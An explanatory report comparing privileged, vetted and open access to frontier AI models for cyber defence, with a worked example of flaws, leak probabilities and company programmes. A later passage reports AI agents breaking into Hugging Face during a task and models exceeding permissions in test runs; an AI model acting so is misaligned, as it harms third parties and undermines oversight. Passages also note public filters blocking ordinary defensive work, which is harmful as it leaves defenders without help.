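# Privileged and open access to frontier AI models: what does restricting access add?

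## Kinds of access and what marginal benefit means

Privileged access to an AI model is access that a developer gives only to chosen users. These users get a model earlier than others do, get a stronger model, or face fewer safeguards. Under open access, anyone may use the model on the same terms, either by downloading it or through a public service. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, privileged access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use. Mozilla's engineers ran it on the browser's code, and Firefox 150, released that April, fixed 271 security flaws that the model had identified. An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use, had led to 22 fixes, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

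Such flaws are software vulnerabilities, which *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines as weaknesses in code that an attacker could exploit. A patch is a change that corrects a vulnerability. The NIST guide reproduced in Alvaka's *What is Enterprise Patch Management?* defines patching as applying such a change to software already installed. Many users can therefore remain exposed after a vendor releases a fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update.

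The gap between 22 and 271 does not measure the value of privileged access, because the two counts differ in tooling as well as in model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the increase to more capable models and a much better harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, chooses its targets and checks its output. Mozilla's engineers built that harness after the first scan, tried it out with Opus 4.6, and switched to Mythos Preview once the harness ran well. Even a clean comparison of the two models would not show whether Firefox users were any safer because other people, including attackers, could not use Mythos Preview at the same time.

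### From internal use to downloadable weights

Access comes in degrees. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum that runs from systems a company reserves for its own staff, through hosted services, to releases in which weights, data and code are all public. (The weights are a model's trained parameters; whoever has them can run the model.)

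The next step beyond internal use is for the developer to give the model to organisations it selects, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Organisations that Anthropic did not select had no standing route to access. Vetted access is wider because it is open to anyone who passes a check of identity and purpose. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, approved defenders meet fewer refusals when they review code for flaws, analyse malware or test a patch, but the service still blocks requests such as credential theft (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). The choice between a hand-picked group and a vetted one affects what the model is used for. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that a developer who selects recipients by field of expertise may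 miss unforeseen contributions.

A public service with safeguards is already open access, since everyone signs up on the same terms and meets the same filters. Downloadable weights are more open still. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that distinguish open-weight models: more people can get them, users can customise them more freely, users can run them on their own machines, the developer cannot withdraw them once released, and the developer cannot easily monitor their use. The fourth property makes publishing weights very different from the other choices on the spectrum, because a developer can widen a restricted programme later but cannot reverse a release of weights.

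Some people cannot use a model even when anyone is allowed to. Solaiman and colleagues separate release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people have the hardware, the skill and a model that works in their language. In early 2025, running the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 locally took eight specialised processors, which cost at least $256,000 before servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best proprietary ones by six to twelve months. The model a person can download is therefore usually not the one a chosen partner is using.

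Outside evaluators' access also varies in depth. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* sorts it into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, based on how much of the system they can see. An evaluator may be one of very few people with access to an unreleased model and still see only its answers.

### What the privilege consists of

The word "privileged" covers several different advantages, and each calls for its own comparison.

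| The advantage | What the user has | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | A model some time before its public release | The best open model now, and the same model after release |
| Stronger | A model that the developer has not released | The best openly available model, in an equally good harness |
| Less filtered | The public model with fewer refusals | The public model with its safeguards on |
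| Subsidised | Credits or a lower price | The same money spent on an open model |

The balance between these advantages shifted during 2026. In April, privileged access mainly offered a stronger model, since independent evaluations put Mythos Preview well ahead of anything public. By December, it mainly offered looser filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use, and Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They score 75.3% and 74.6% respectively on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's table gives a score only for Mythos 5.2 (76.3% on a test called CyScenarioBench), so it does not show how much the filters reduce performance for public users in the field they restrict most. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in May with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which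 it trained mainly to refuse less. It did not intend the first preview to be much more capable than the public GPT‑5.5.

Comparing Mythos 5.2 with a public model from the spring therefore overstates the benefit of privileged access, because part of the difference comes from progress that all Fable 5.2 users also get.

Estimates of what restricted access adds also need to account for price and subsidies. Anthropic charged Project Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), and committed $100 million in usage credits. That was five times the price of Opus 4.6, according to the list prices in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). If a partner found flaws with $1 million of credits, the relevant comparison is what Opus 4.6 would have found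 with five times as many tokens. Credits also don't require restricted access, since a developer can pay for open-source maintainers to use a model that everyone else can buy.

Even careful studies are limited to the comparison groups available. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares large US firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not, and notes that his estimates compare the model with the AI tools those other firms had, rather than with no AI. His main comparison group is Chinese technology firms, which also could not use Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's models. The Chinese models they could use were further behind, so the gap he measures may be wider than the gap between Mythos Preview and the best publicly available model. Mosk also checks the result against large non-Chinese firms, but only up to May 2026, because some of them may have joined the Mythos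 Preview programme in June.

### The model effect and the exclusivity effect

The marginal benefit of privileged access is the difference in outcome between privileged and open access. It involves two effects that are easy to confuse. The model effect is what a user gains from using the restricted model instead of the best openly available one. The exclusivity effect is what changes because others cannot use the restricted model, holding the user's own model fixed.

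The model effect is not a reason to exclude anyone. If Mythos Preview found flaws that Opus 4.6 missed, it would have found them for Mozilla under open access too. A chosen user has the model under either policy, so its marginal benefit from restriction is the exclusivity effect alone. An excluded user loses the model effect and may or may not benefit from others lacking the model as well.

In security, the benefit of restricting access depends on attackers. Mosk argues that finding a flaw is valuable only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it. Even a large count of flaws found therefore doesn't show whether excluding others had any benefit. The relevant measure is the number of flaws that attackers know about and the vendor has not yet fixed.

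### An example with 100 flaws

In this invented example, a vendor's product has 100 flaws. The public model finds 30 of them and the restricted model finds 80. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish a candidate report from a confirmed vulnerability and from a fix that maintainers accept. Each step takes staff time, so not every flaw found gets fixed. Suppose that in the period a vendor with the restricted model fixes 60 flaws and a vendor with the public model fixes 25.

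Suppose also that attackers' finds are independent of which flaws the vendor fixed. The number of flaws that attackers know and can still use is then

attackers' finds × (1 − share of all flaws fixed).

| Who has the restricted model | Chosen vendor | Excluded vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen vendors only; attackers have the public model | 30 × 0.40 = 12 | 30 × 0.75 = 22.5 |
| Everyone (open access) | 80 × 0.40 = 32 | 80 × 0.40 = 32 |
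| Chosen vendors, and attackers who obtain it anyway | 80 × 0.40 = 32 | 80 × 0.75 = 60 |

Open access here means attackers use the model as freely as vendors do, which best describes models with downloadable weights. The figures would be different for a public service with safeguards, depending on how many attackers the filters stop and how much the filters hinder vendors.

While the restriction holds, the chosen vendor has 12 exposed flaws, compared with 32 under open access. This reduction of 20 is the exclusivity effect. The model effect is the reduction from using the better model instead of the public one, which would have left the vendor with 22.5 exposed flaws, so it is 10.5.

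The excluded vendor also does better than under open access, with 22.5 against 32, even though it has the weaker tool. With these numbers, attackers would gain more from the restricted model than the vendor's extra fixing could offset. If attackers obtain the model anyway, by stealing it or building an equal one, exclusivity no longer helps the chosen vendor, which is at 32, the same as under open access. It harms the excluded vendor, which is at 60 instead of 32.

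If attackers have the restricted model for the whole period with probability *p*, and otherwise not at all, the excluded vendor should prefer open access once *p* is a little over one in four, because its expected number, 22.5 + 37.5*p*, then exceeds 32. The chosen vendor has reason to favour restriction at any risk of a leak, since at worst it does as well as it would under open access. Its opinion of the policy is therefore a poor guide to how the policy affects everyone else.

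The word "others" covers both attackers and other vendors, but in the example the chosen vendor gains only from attackers' lack of the model and not from other vendors' lack of it. If every vendor had the restricted model and no attacker did, each would be left with 12 flaws. A vendor without access is left with 10.5 more flaws in the good case and 28 more in the bad one. A short list of recipients is therefore justified only to the extent that a longer one would let the model reach attackers.

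The conclusion also depends on the baseline. If the developer had kept the model for internal use, both vendors would have been at 22.5. Compared with that, restricted release seems to benefit some and harm no one, as long as the model does not leak. Open access looks worse for both, unless vendors can fix about 72 flaws in the period instead of 60.

The assumption of independence is probably wrong. Before AI tools, separate parties rarely found the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) put the rate of rediscovery at 12.7% across more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. But in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a 2026 post to a security mailing list, Greg KH, a maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), reported that different groups were sending in the same kernel issue within the few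 days it takes to merge a fix. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed the duplicates on people running the same tools over the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. These accounts suggest that users of similar models find similar flaws, though none of them measures a rate, and they concern people who reported flaws rather than exploited them.

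At the opposite extreme, the public model always finds the same 30 flaws and the restricted model always finds the same 80, including those 30. Under open access, a vendor that fixes 60 of the 80 has 20 left that attackers know about. If attackers obtain a restricted model, the chosen vendor again has 20 left and the excluded vendor has 55. This follows the earlier pattern, but while the restriction holds, the excluded vendor does better. It has fixed 25 of the 30 flaws that attackers can find, so it has 5 left. The chosen vendor, if it fixes flaws in no particular order, has an average of 7.5 left, because much of its work went into flaws that attackers could not yet find. Those repairs help only once attackers get an equal model. In this version, the restricted period is valuable as a head start, which lasts from the first privileged access until then, and a vendor that cannot clear its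 backlog in that time wastes part of it.

The example also ignores differences in severity between real flaws. Mozilla rated 180 of its 271 flaws as high severity, but attackers usually have to combine several such flaws to compromise Firefox. The example leaves out independent researchers too. Mosk finds that researchers who had searched the chosen firms' code turned to other firms' products, which may have given some excluded vendors help they would not otherwise have had.

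### From marginal risk to marginal benefit

People in AI policy began asking "compared with what?" during the debate over open-weight models. Early warnings often showed that such a model could supply dangerous information without checking whether a web search could supply it too. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others, which proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add relative to either closed models or existing technology.

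In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned the proposal into a six-step procedure. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, presents evidence of added risk, estimates how easily new defences could meet it, and states what remains uncertain or assumed. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In their own two trial runs, they judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws and considerable for faked sexual images of real people. They allowed the baseline to be a hypothetical restricted release, and cautioned against assuming that a closed model is safe without checking how well its safeguards hold.

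OpenAI applied a test of this kind to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares gpt-oss with models already available, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. It gives the difference more weight than in earlier releases because a developer can do little once the weights are out. Most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

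Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework offers no way to weigh the marginal benefits of releasing a model against the marginal risk, and that it does not count what is lost by not releasing one. A test of marginal benefit starts from that gap and asks what good it does to reserve for some users a model that everyone could have. The framework's steps carry over with little change. One names the user and the task, establishes what that user could do with the best open model, looks for evidence of the difference that restriction makes, and asks how soon attackers will catch up. The main addition is to count the effects on those left out. In the 100-flaw example, a test of marginal risk would count the rise in attackers' finds from 30 to 80 under open access, while a test of marginal benefit would also count the rise in the excluded vendor's fixes from 25 to 60.

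In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models in flaw-finding as low. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best detection tools and would invest in using them. Those tools included ones built on open models, so the assumed advantage did not depend on secrecy. Privileged access tries to secure that advantage by selecting who can use a model.

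## The case for giving vetted users access first

The case for letting chosen defenders use a model before everyone else rests on four premises:

1. The restricted model does something that attackers cannot yet do with other tools.
2. Restriction keeps the model from attackers for a useful time.
3. The recipients use that time to fix what matters.
4. The loss to everyone left out is smaller than the gain.

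Later sections test each premise against the evidence. The 100-flaw example shows what happens when one fails. If the restricted model finds only the 30 flaws that the public model finds, keeping it from attackers achieves nothing. If the chosen vendor has the better model but fixes no more flaws than an excluded vendor, it ends up just as exposed. Restricting access only delays exposure unless vendors fix flaws in the meantime.

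### Differential access and the adaptation buffer

The argument is older than Mythos Preview. In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Asymmetry by Design*, a paper on differential access, which means shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. IAPS recommends a different approach for each of three levels of risk. Developers should promote access to lower-risk capabilities, through open access and active efforts to get important defenders to adopt them. They should manage access to medium-risk capabilities by controlling distribution and putting certain defenders first. For higher-risk capabilities, they should deny access by default, with exceptions for a few selected defenders.

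All three approaches give some defenders access, so even the strictest differs from withholding a dangerous model from everyone. Withholding it entirely does nothing to help a hospital or a browser maker once attackers steal the model or build their own. The level of risk also changes over time. When attackers can download a model that does the same work, keeping the original from defenders no longer protects anyone, and developers should promote access to a capability they once had reason to deny.

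After Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) pointed out in *Beyond Glasswing* that the 2025 report they co-wrote had proposed a "rapid response force of keystone defenders", made up of AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three organisations became Glasswing partners.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare the time gained by restricting access to an "adaptation buffer", a term they take from other researchers. The buffer is the period between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability (one that helps both attackers and defenders) and its wide availability, when society can build up its defences. This period matters in cybersecurity because AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than fixing them. Fixing takes time because the developer and every administrator who installs a patch have to test it for conflicts. A faulty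 update can cause wide disruption, as in 2024, when one from the security company CrowdStrike affected airports around the world.

Defenders' head start can be shorter than the buffer. It begins only when they get the model, and it ends early if a capable attacker steals the model or builds an equally capable one before the capability spreads. A single developer also cannot decide how long the buffer lasts, because its rivals are working on similar models. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models have lagged the best models by about eight months.

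They also list drawbacks. Restriction delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The buffer is also wasted if no one uses it. They compare this risk to China's zero-Covid policy, which suppressed the virus at home. Too few elderly people got vaccinated during that time, and the policy ended in a wave of deaths. They want governments to help decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that a water utility can run, and pay for engineers to install them.

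Both companies have since taken some steps in this direction. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. In October Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that offers on-site engineers to the people defending power grids, water systems and transport networks. It acknowledged in the same announcement that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

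### Anthropic's chosen group

Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Around 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, for a total of roughly 50. Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, in addition to up to $100 million in usage credits.

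In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. They included Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, the identity software company Okta, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

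Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. It wanted the most important software repaired before then. It could not yet release Mythos Preview to everyone because, it wrote, neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards robust enough to stop misuse of models that capable. But it also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so members were at most about 0.1% of that number.

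Later in June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public but blocked dual-use cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, went to Glasswing members as the successor to Mythos Preview. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was hard to build safeguards that were both strong and precise. It seems to have dealt with this by accepting less precise safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on its public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work.

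With the split, people outside security lose much less from restriction. A biologist or an accountant who could not use Mythos Preview at all in April could use Fable 5 in full for most purposes. An excluded defender gains much less, because the filters are tightest in the field where that defender wants help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The split also makes the head start depend on both the filters and the vetting, because attackers can now reach the underlying model, with only the filters between them and its offensive abilities.

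In August Anthropic began giving business customers results from Claude Mythos 5 without letting them prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can prompt a model directly and steer it towards harm. Customers can therefore use Mythos 5 inside a product called Claude Security, which scans their code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. A person must approve every patch. This works as long as customers scan only code they own, because a detailed finding about someone else's software is as useful to an attacker as to its maintainer.

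### OpenAI's broad verification

OpenAI started with an identity check when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. OpenAI preferred objective criteria and automated checks to case-by-case decisions, and did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In its view, the risk depends on the model, who is using it and how.

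OpenAI was also more confident in its filters. It judged its April safeguards good enough for broad release of its current models and expected them to suffice for somewhat stronger ones. It was more cautious with GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a variant of GPT‑5.4 trained to refuse less and to help analyse compiled software without the source code. OpenAI released that model first to a limited set of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

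The disagreement came partly from what each company was restricting. An attacker who got into Trusted Access in April would mostly have gained a less restricted version of a public model, while one who got into Glasswing would have gained abilities that no public service offered. A developer has more reason to keep the group of users small when a leak would give attackers something new.

### Leakage, coverage and speed

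Every additional recipient is another way for an attacker to get in. If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *q* of letting an attacker use the model during the head start, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* were one in a thousand, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200, and 95% with 3,000. In the 100-flaw example, an excluded vendor did better under open access once the chance of a leak passed roughly 25%. At this value of *q*, that happens at about 290 recipients.

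This calculation makes broad verification look worse than it is. The 100-flaw example assumed that attackers who got the model kept it for the whole period, but a developer can close a misused account on a hosted service. Broad programmes probably leak more often, but each leak does less damage than a theft of the model's weights. Counting organisations also understates the risk from the narrow group, because access leaks through individuals and a large company has many of them. Anthropic now allows up to 25 approved users per organisation in the tier that Glasswing members are joining. If all of the roughly 200 organisations used all their places, about 5,000 people would have access, which is comparable to the thousands of individuals in OpenAI's programme.

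When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the patch benefits, so giving access to 50 well-chosen vendors can protect more people than giving it to thousands of consultants. But a vendor's patch won't fix a hospital's badly configured network or help it notice an intruder. Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first cohort leaned heavily towards large US firms, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the money and staff for security. A company drawing up a list may also overlook the maintainer of a small software package that many products depend on. Both the maintainer and the hospital can apply to a broad programme, but a hospital that passes the identity check may still lack the staff to use the model.

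A developer can start quickly with a hand-picked group because it has only a few dozen organisations to deal with, but the group grows slowly. Glasswing took about two months to add its second set of members. If attackers had obtained an equal model in December, a partner from the April launch would have had eight months to prepare, a member that joined in June about six, and an organisation that first got a Mythos model through Anthropic's October programme about two. The October organisations were at less of a disadvantage than this suggests, because they received Mythos 5.1 and so had a new head start on whatever it added.

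### The terms in late 2026

By the end of 2026 each company had adopted part of the other's approach. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of its Opus and Sonnet models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members move into the most permissive of three tiers, where Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each organisation. OpenAI became more selective about who could use its strongest security model. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber to a select group of customers it had already approved, with the rest of their tier to follow over the coming weeks.

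OpenAI now calls its access scheme Daybreak, though organisations still apply through the Trusted Access form. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Penetration testing means trying to break into a system with the owner's permission, and an exploit is a working way to use a flaw.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Limits |
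|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users; joint review with the US government |
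| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, code review, incident response, checking patches | General models only |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals | Advanced flaw research, exploit testing | Newest model to selected customers first |

All three Anthropic tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid plan and a government photo ID can apply for a kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in April. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days for the Defense tier and two weeks for the Red Team tier, where high demand is causing delays. It sets no target for the Specialized tier. To qualify for Specialized access, an organisation that runs critical infrastructure must also show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team access.

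The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced security requests, such as developing exploits. The public GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model under Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Blue adds almost nothing for these advanced requests, but it helps with more ordinary defensive work, which the public service's filters sometimes block.

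Both companies also help more defenders without giving them access to the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which security and consulting firms, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, keep access to Daybreak models and use them on their customers' behalf. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for managed services, in which customers receive only finished work that the service provider's staff have reviewed.

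Google also gave vetted defenders first access to Gemini 4 Argon when it launched the model in September, according to Riley (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*. Shao adds that Google's Fairwind Program gives these defenders the model without its cyber guardrails.

### Was safety a cover for scarce capacity or marketing?

A sceptic could attribute restricted access to a shortage of computing capacity rather than to safety. A company that couldn't run its largest model for everyone would have to ration it, and it would look better to the public if it did so through a programme to defend critical software than through a waiting list.

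The Fable and Mythos split is good evidence against a shortage of chips as the explanation for restricting access from June onwards. The two are the same model, so answering a question with Fable 5 should take about as much computing as answering it with Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 restricted. Anthropic also treats the two alike when it rations use. On its Max and Ultra plans, Mythos and Fable models together can take up to half of a subscriber's weekly allowance.

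It is harder to judge whether scarce capacity explains the restriction in April and May. Mythos Preview had no public counterpart then, and its price, five times that of Opus 4.6, is consistent with a model that was expensive to run. But a high price can ration capacity without a partner list, and Anthropic was giving its partners credits to use the model more. Scarce capacity may well have made restriction easier to accept, even if it was not the reason.

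There is more evidence for the suspicion that restricting access is marketing. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. The company released four security models in 2026 and hired a chief revenue officer from the security software industry. The research firm Gartner expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to nearly double that year, to $51.3 billion. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release also advertises how strong it is, and outsiders without access cannot easily check the claim. Ee and Kraprayoon cite Anthropic's claims about Mythos as an example.

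Outsiders with access can test how capable these models are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Mythos through a simulated corporate cyberattack with 32 steps, and the model completed it in three of ten runs. No earlier model had done so. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT‑5.5 had completed it in two of ten. Mythos's ability was real, but Anthropic was the only company with such a model for just a few weeks, and a difference of one run in ten means little. OpenAI said that GPT‑6 Cyber beat its general-purpose GPT‑6 Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular, an AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, according to Riley.

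A restriction makes users safer if attackers lack the model and vendors fix the flaws in their software, even if the developer's motive is commercial. The motive matters more for when the restriction ends and who gets access. A company that is short of chips will lift the restriction when the chips arrive, and a company that wants customers will favour partners who might become customers. Neither decision depends much on how many flaws remain unfixed.

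### Can attackers get past the checks?

Some attackers will get through the vetting. They may lie on the form, take over an approved account or already work for an approved firm. OpenAI says on its application page that it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse. Its contract forbids customers from sharing credentials or reselling access without consent, but this deters criminals much less than companies with a reputation to lose.

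Both companies have tightened technical controls as well. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September, and by default it accepts programs' requests to GPT‑6 Cyber only from approved networks. Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins in its Defense tier from 15 December, as it already does in the two higher tiers, where organisations must also run background checks. By default, Anthropic keeps records of what members do to look for misuse. These measures have gaps, because Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they have the required controls, and some with an exemption can use the models internally without Anthropic retaining their data.

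The checks can still be worthwhile if they keep most attackers out and expose some of the rest. They work best against criminals with little money or patience, who would otherwise sign up. They do less against a state intelligence service, which has the resources to set up a plausible company, steal a model or help build one. The length of defenders' head start over such a service depends mainly on the developer's security and on how soon comparable models are built elsewhere. Even when monitoring leads the developer to close an attacker's account, the attacker still knows about any flaws found before then.

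Vetting the user does not control what the model does, either. In July, AI agents running in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task from OpenAI. OpenAI has since built a test that gives a model a difficult assignment and puts easy targets within reach, which the model has no permission to attack. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber exceeded its permissions in 5.51% of runs and GPT‑6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI observed no violations by GPT‑6 Cyber when the model had the instructions.

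## The case for open access

The July break-in at Hugging Face also gave supporters of open models a good example. The company's security staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models through commercial services, but the services' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. With it, they analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs within the company.

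Hugging Face already had open access to those commercial models. Vetted access with looser filters might have prevented the refusals, but the company would still have had to send its credentials to someone else's servers. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

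### A public service or downloadable weights

Supporters of open access want different things. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in June 2026 for "open and market-based access" to the best cybersecurity models. Under this view, a bank or a hospital should be able to buy what Apple can get. A publicly available service would be enough for that.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, argues that downloadable weights let customers adapt a model, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Downloadable weights also help users when the developer is short of chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, but other companies can host a model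 once they have its weights.

The letter asks Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models but does not ask any company to publish its strongest model. OpenAI could therefore sign it while keeping its best models closed. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "we really believe in access", as Fortune (2026) reported. Supporting open weights in general is evidently also compatible with accepting early access to a restricted model, since four of Project Glasswing's eleven launch partners (CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia) were among the first 25 signatories, as was Mozilla.

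### The system matters more than the model

Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that restricting Mythos Preview withheld less than people supposed. Finding and fixing flaws involves choosing which code to examine, spotting the flaw, ruling out false alarms and writing a fix that maintainers will accept. Fort says cheap public models can already do much of the spotting once a good harness has narrowed the search. If he is right, the scarce part is the harness and the expertise of the people who build it. AISLE sells this expertise, but it had also reported many confirmed flaws in widely used software before Mythos Preview existed.

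Fort also argues that a cheap model can be run on everything, while the user of an expensive one has to guess where to look. Suppose a cheap model finds a certain flaw in one pass out of five, and the passes are independent. Ten passes will find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, compared with 80% for a single pass by a model that finds it four times in five. The cheapest model Fort tested cost less than a two-hundredth of what Glasswing participants paid per input token, so ten passes are easily affordable.

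The calculation fails if the cheap model cannot follow the reasoning needed to find the flaw, because it will then miss the flaw on every pass. Repeated passes also produce more false alarms. If a model wrongly flags sound code in 5% of passes, it has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten passes. Fort accepts that false alarms are a serious problem and considers them another reason to invest in the harness.

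He also concedes that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable, and that it may be better than other models at building working exploits. He thinks this matters less for a defensive programme, because defenders mostly need to find, rank and fix flaws. But that is a reason to restrict exploit building, since if attackers want an ability that most defenders rarely need, withholding it does defenders little harm. OpenAI makes roughly this distinction between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

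Fort's argument also weakens the complaint that restriction harms those left out. If the model matters less than the people and tools around it, a hospital outside Glasswing lost little by not having Mythos Preview and needs engineers more than it needs the model. R Street argues both that open models already match Mythos on some flaws and that tiered access leaves excluded defenders exposed. Both claims can be true only if the restricted model is much better at some tasks defenders need done.

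### Defenders outside the list

R Street argues that any list will leave out most of the organisations that have to defend themselves, and that the omissions won't be random. Many of the large companies in Glasswing's first group were also among the early users of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. Companies that depend on a developer's or an official's favour also have reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists they could have spent on security.

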